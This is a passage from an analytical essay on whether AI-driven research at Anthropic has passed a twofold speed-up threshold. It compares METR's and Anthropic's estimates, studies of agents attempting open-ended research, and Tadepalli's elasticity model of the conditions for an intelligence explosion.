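Even so, people who have seen much of the same evidence disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the twofold threshold. In August Anthropic reported publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that exceeding 2 overall seemed "plausible". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In September Anthropic again put itself below the threshold in the system card it published with Claude Opus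 5.5. According to Mowshowitz, the card gave a speed-up of at least 1.5.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not on the assessment team, went further and wrote that Anthropic seems to have crossed it.

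Part of this disagreement is about which baseline to use. Suppose the pace is exactly twice the old one, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without that contribution the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI has multiplied it by 2/1.2, or about 1.67, which is below the threshold. But AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers before October 2025. If it had supplied a fifth of the old pace, the pace without any AI would now be 1.0, and AI would have doubled it. Anthropic could settle this by stating whether it is comparing the current pace with last year's or with the pace of a company that has no AI.

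An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether the true figure is above or below 2. A scientist who wanted to announce a discovery would wait until the whole interval was above 2, but someone who wanted an early warning would act much sooner, because preparing a few months too early does less harm than preparing too late. METR calls 2 an early-warning threshold, which favours acting sooner, but such a threshold needs a rule for doubtful cases before the results come in.

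McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stands against its thresholds. By 24 November, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) was listing a TechCrunch headline in which Anthropic warns that it is "very close" to recursive self-improvement. That claim is much harder to check than "below a factor of 2" because it doesn't specify a distance.

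### Checks on the research itself

Outside researchers have also tried giving an AI system a research question and asking experts to judge the answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The answers were not public, so the agents couldn't have remembered them. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

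Two failures are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. Agents that could satisfy the original authors 77% of the time would still fail twice in a row in about one out of 20 pairs of attempts. The original authors may also have favoured their own approach to the question. The study is useful because in both cases the agents managed the engineering but fell short on the research as a whole. This is consistent with McCandlish's summary of METR's assessment, which is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

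Ramez Naam, who disputes METR's trend in time horizons, also doubts that there is an acceleration. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he concluded that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat. If he is right, these results are evidence against a general acceleration of AI's research ability. However, they come from one company and measure how well AI does research, while METR's assessment of Anthropic measured how fast models improve. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written that spring, Benjamin Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

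### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's staff report a twelvefold gain in productivity, yet the models improve only about twice as fast. Both figures could be right, though someone may be exaggerating. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work on a new model 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45% unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 45 + 55/12, or about 50 days.

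The measures can differ widely even when nobody has made a mistake. In a hypothetical company, projects used to take 100 days: 40 for coding, 20 for waiting while experiments ran, and 40 for deciding what to try and checking the results. AI now leads the coding and does it ten times as fast, so a project takes 64 days.

- The automation index is 40% if the company weights tasks by the time they used to take.
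- The programmers truthfully report a tenfold gain.
- The company finishes projects 1.56 times as fast.
- If each advance now takes 1.56 times as much research as the last generation's did, the models improve at exactly the old pace.
- An outside test of whether AI can carry out a whole project alone finds that it can't.

Someone who saw only the programmers' reports would think an intelligence explosion had begun, but the last two results, taken alone, suggest that nothing has changed. The measures also have different baselines. The staff compare working with AI to working without it, while METR compares this year with an earlier period in which people were already using AI.

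### Will the loop keep itself going?

AI research can speed up this year without speeding up further next year. An intelligence explosion can last without more people or chips only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of the next one. Economists express the strength of such a feedback loop with elasticities, each of which is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%.

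Cunningham and colleagues, in a paper of September 2026, propose measuring these elasticities directly, without modelling every step from better AI to faster research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, instead derives them from a model of research tasks. This requires more assumptions, as he acknowledges, but allows him to use past data. He gives two conditions for an explosion. They concern two ways in which AI can improve as a researcher:

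- capability, which here means the share of research tasks that AI can do at all;
- efficiency, the amount of research that AI gets out of each unit of computing on those tasks.

Neither doing more tasks nor doing them more efficiently is enough alone. If AI can do 80% of the tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining 20%. When a project needs every task in fixed proportions, this makes research at most five times as fast, however efficient AI becomes at its share. Tadepalli assumes that doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another, which raises the limit to about 62 times. If AI instead learns to do every task but gets no more efficient, a company with 1,000 researchers, and enough chips to run the equivalent of 1,000 more, can at most double its research.

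In the model, A is the level of AI technology, R is the amount of research, δ is a constant, and technology improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β).

The other symbols describe how the loop works:

- β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.
- λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts.
- η is the percentage by which efficiency rises when A rises by 1%.
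- μ is the percentage by which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks when A rises by 1%.
- σ measures how easily one task can make up for another, from 0 (not at all) towards 1. Tadepalli uses 0.61.

The returns to efficiency and to capability are then

r_E = λη/β and r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β).

An explosion happens if both returns are greater than 1, and the lower one determines its speed. The technology level, A, also becomes infinite in finite time under exactly the same conditions. A has no natural units, which is the problem Ord raised about scales, but the two returns are ratios that don't depend on the units chosen for it.

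Tadepalli estimates r_C at 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and r_E at 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both best estimates are above 1, but the one for efficiency, r_E, is only slightly above. At 1.07, each doubling of the total research done so far, after allowing for duplication, would eventually raise the growth rate by only about 5%, while at 0.9 it would lower the growth rate by about 7%. He then ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges, and found an explosion in 49% of the runs.

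The 49% reflects how little the inputs settle the question and is not a forecast. The capability estimate relies on METR's time horizon, which covers a narrow range of tasks, and assumes that the rare, very long tasks follow a particular statistical pattern. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which could stop an explosion that the simulations allow. It also holds the number of chips fixed, although developers are buying more.

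The comparison between the two returns is more reliable, since the return for efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. An explosion happened in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten. Developers could narrow the range by reporting, every few months, how much computing their newest systems need to complete a fixed set of research tasks that older systems could already do. The share of research that Claude leads and the length of task that OpenAI's intern can finish don't measure how much computing the systems need.
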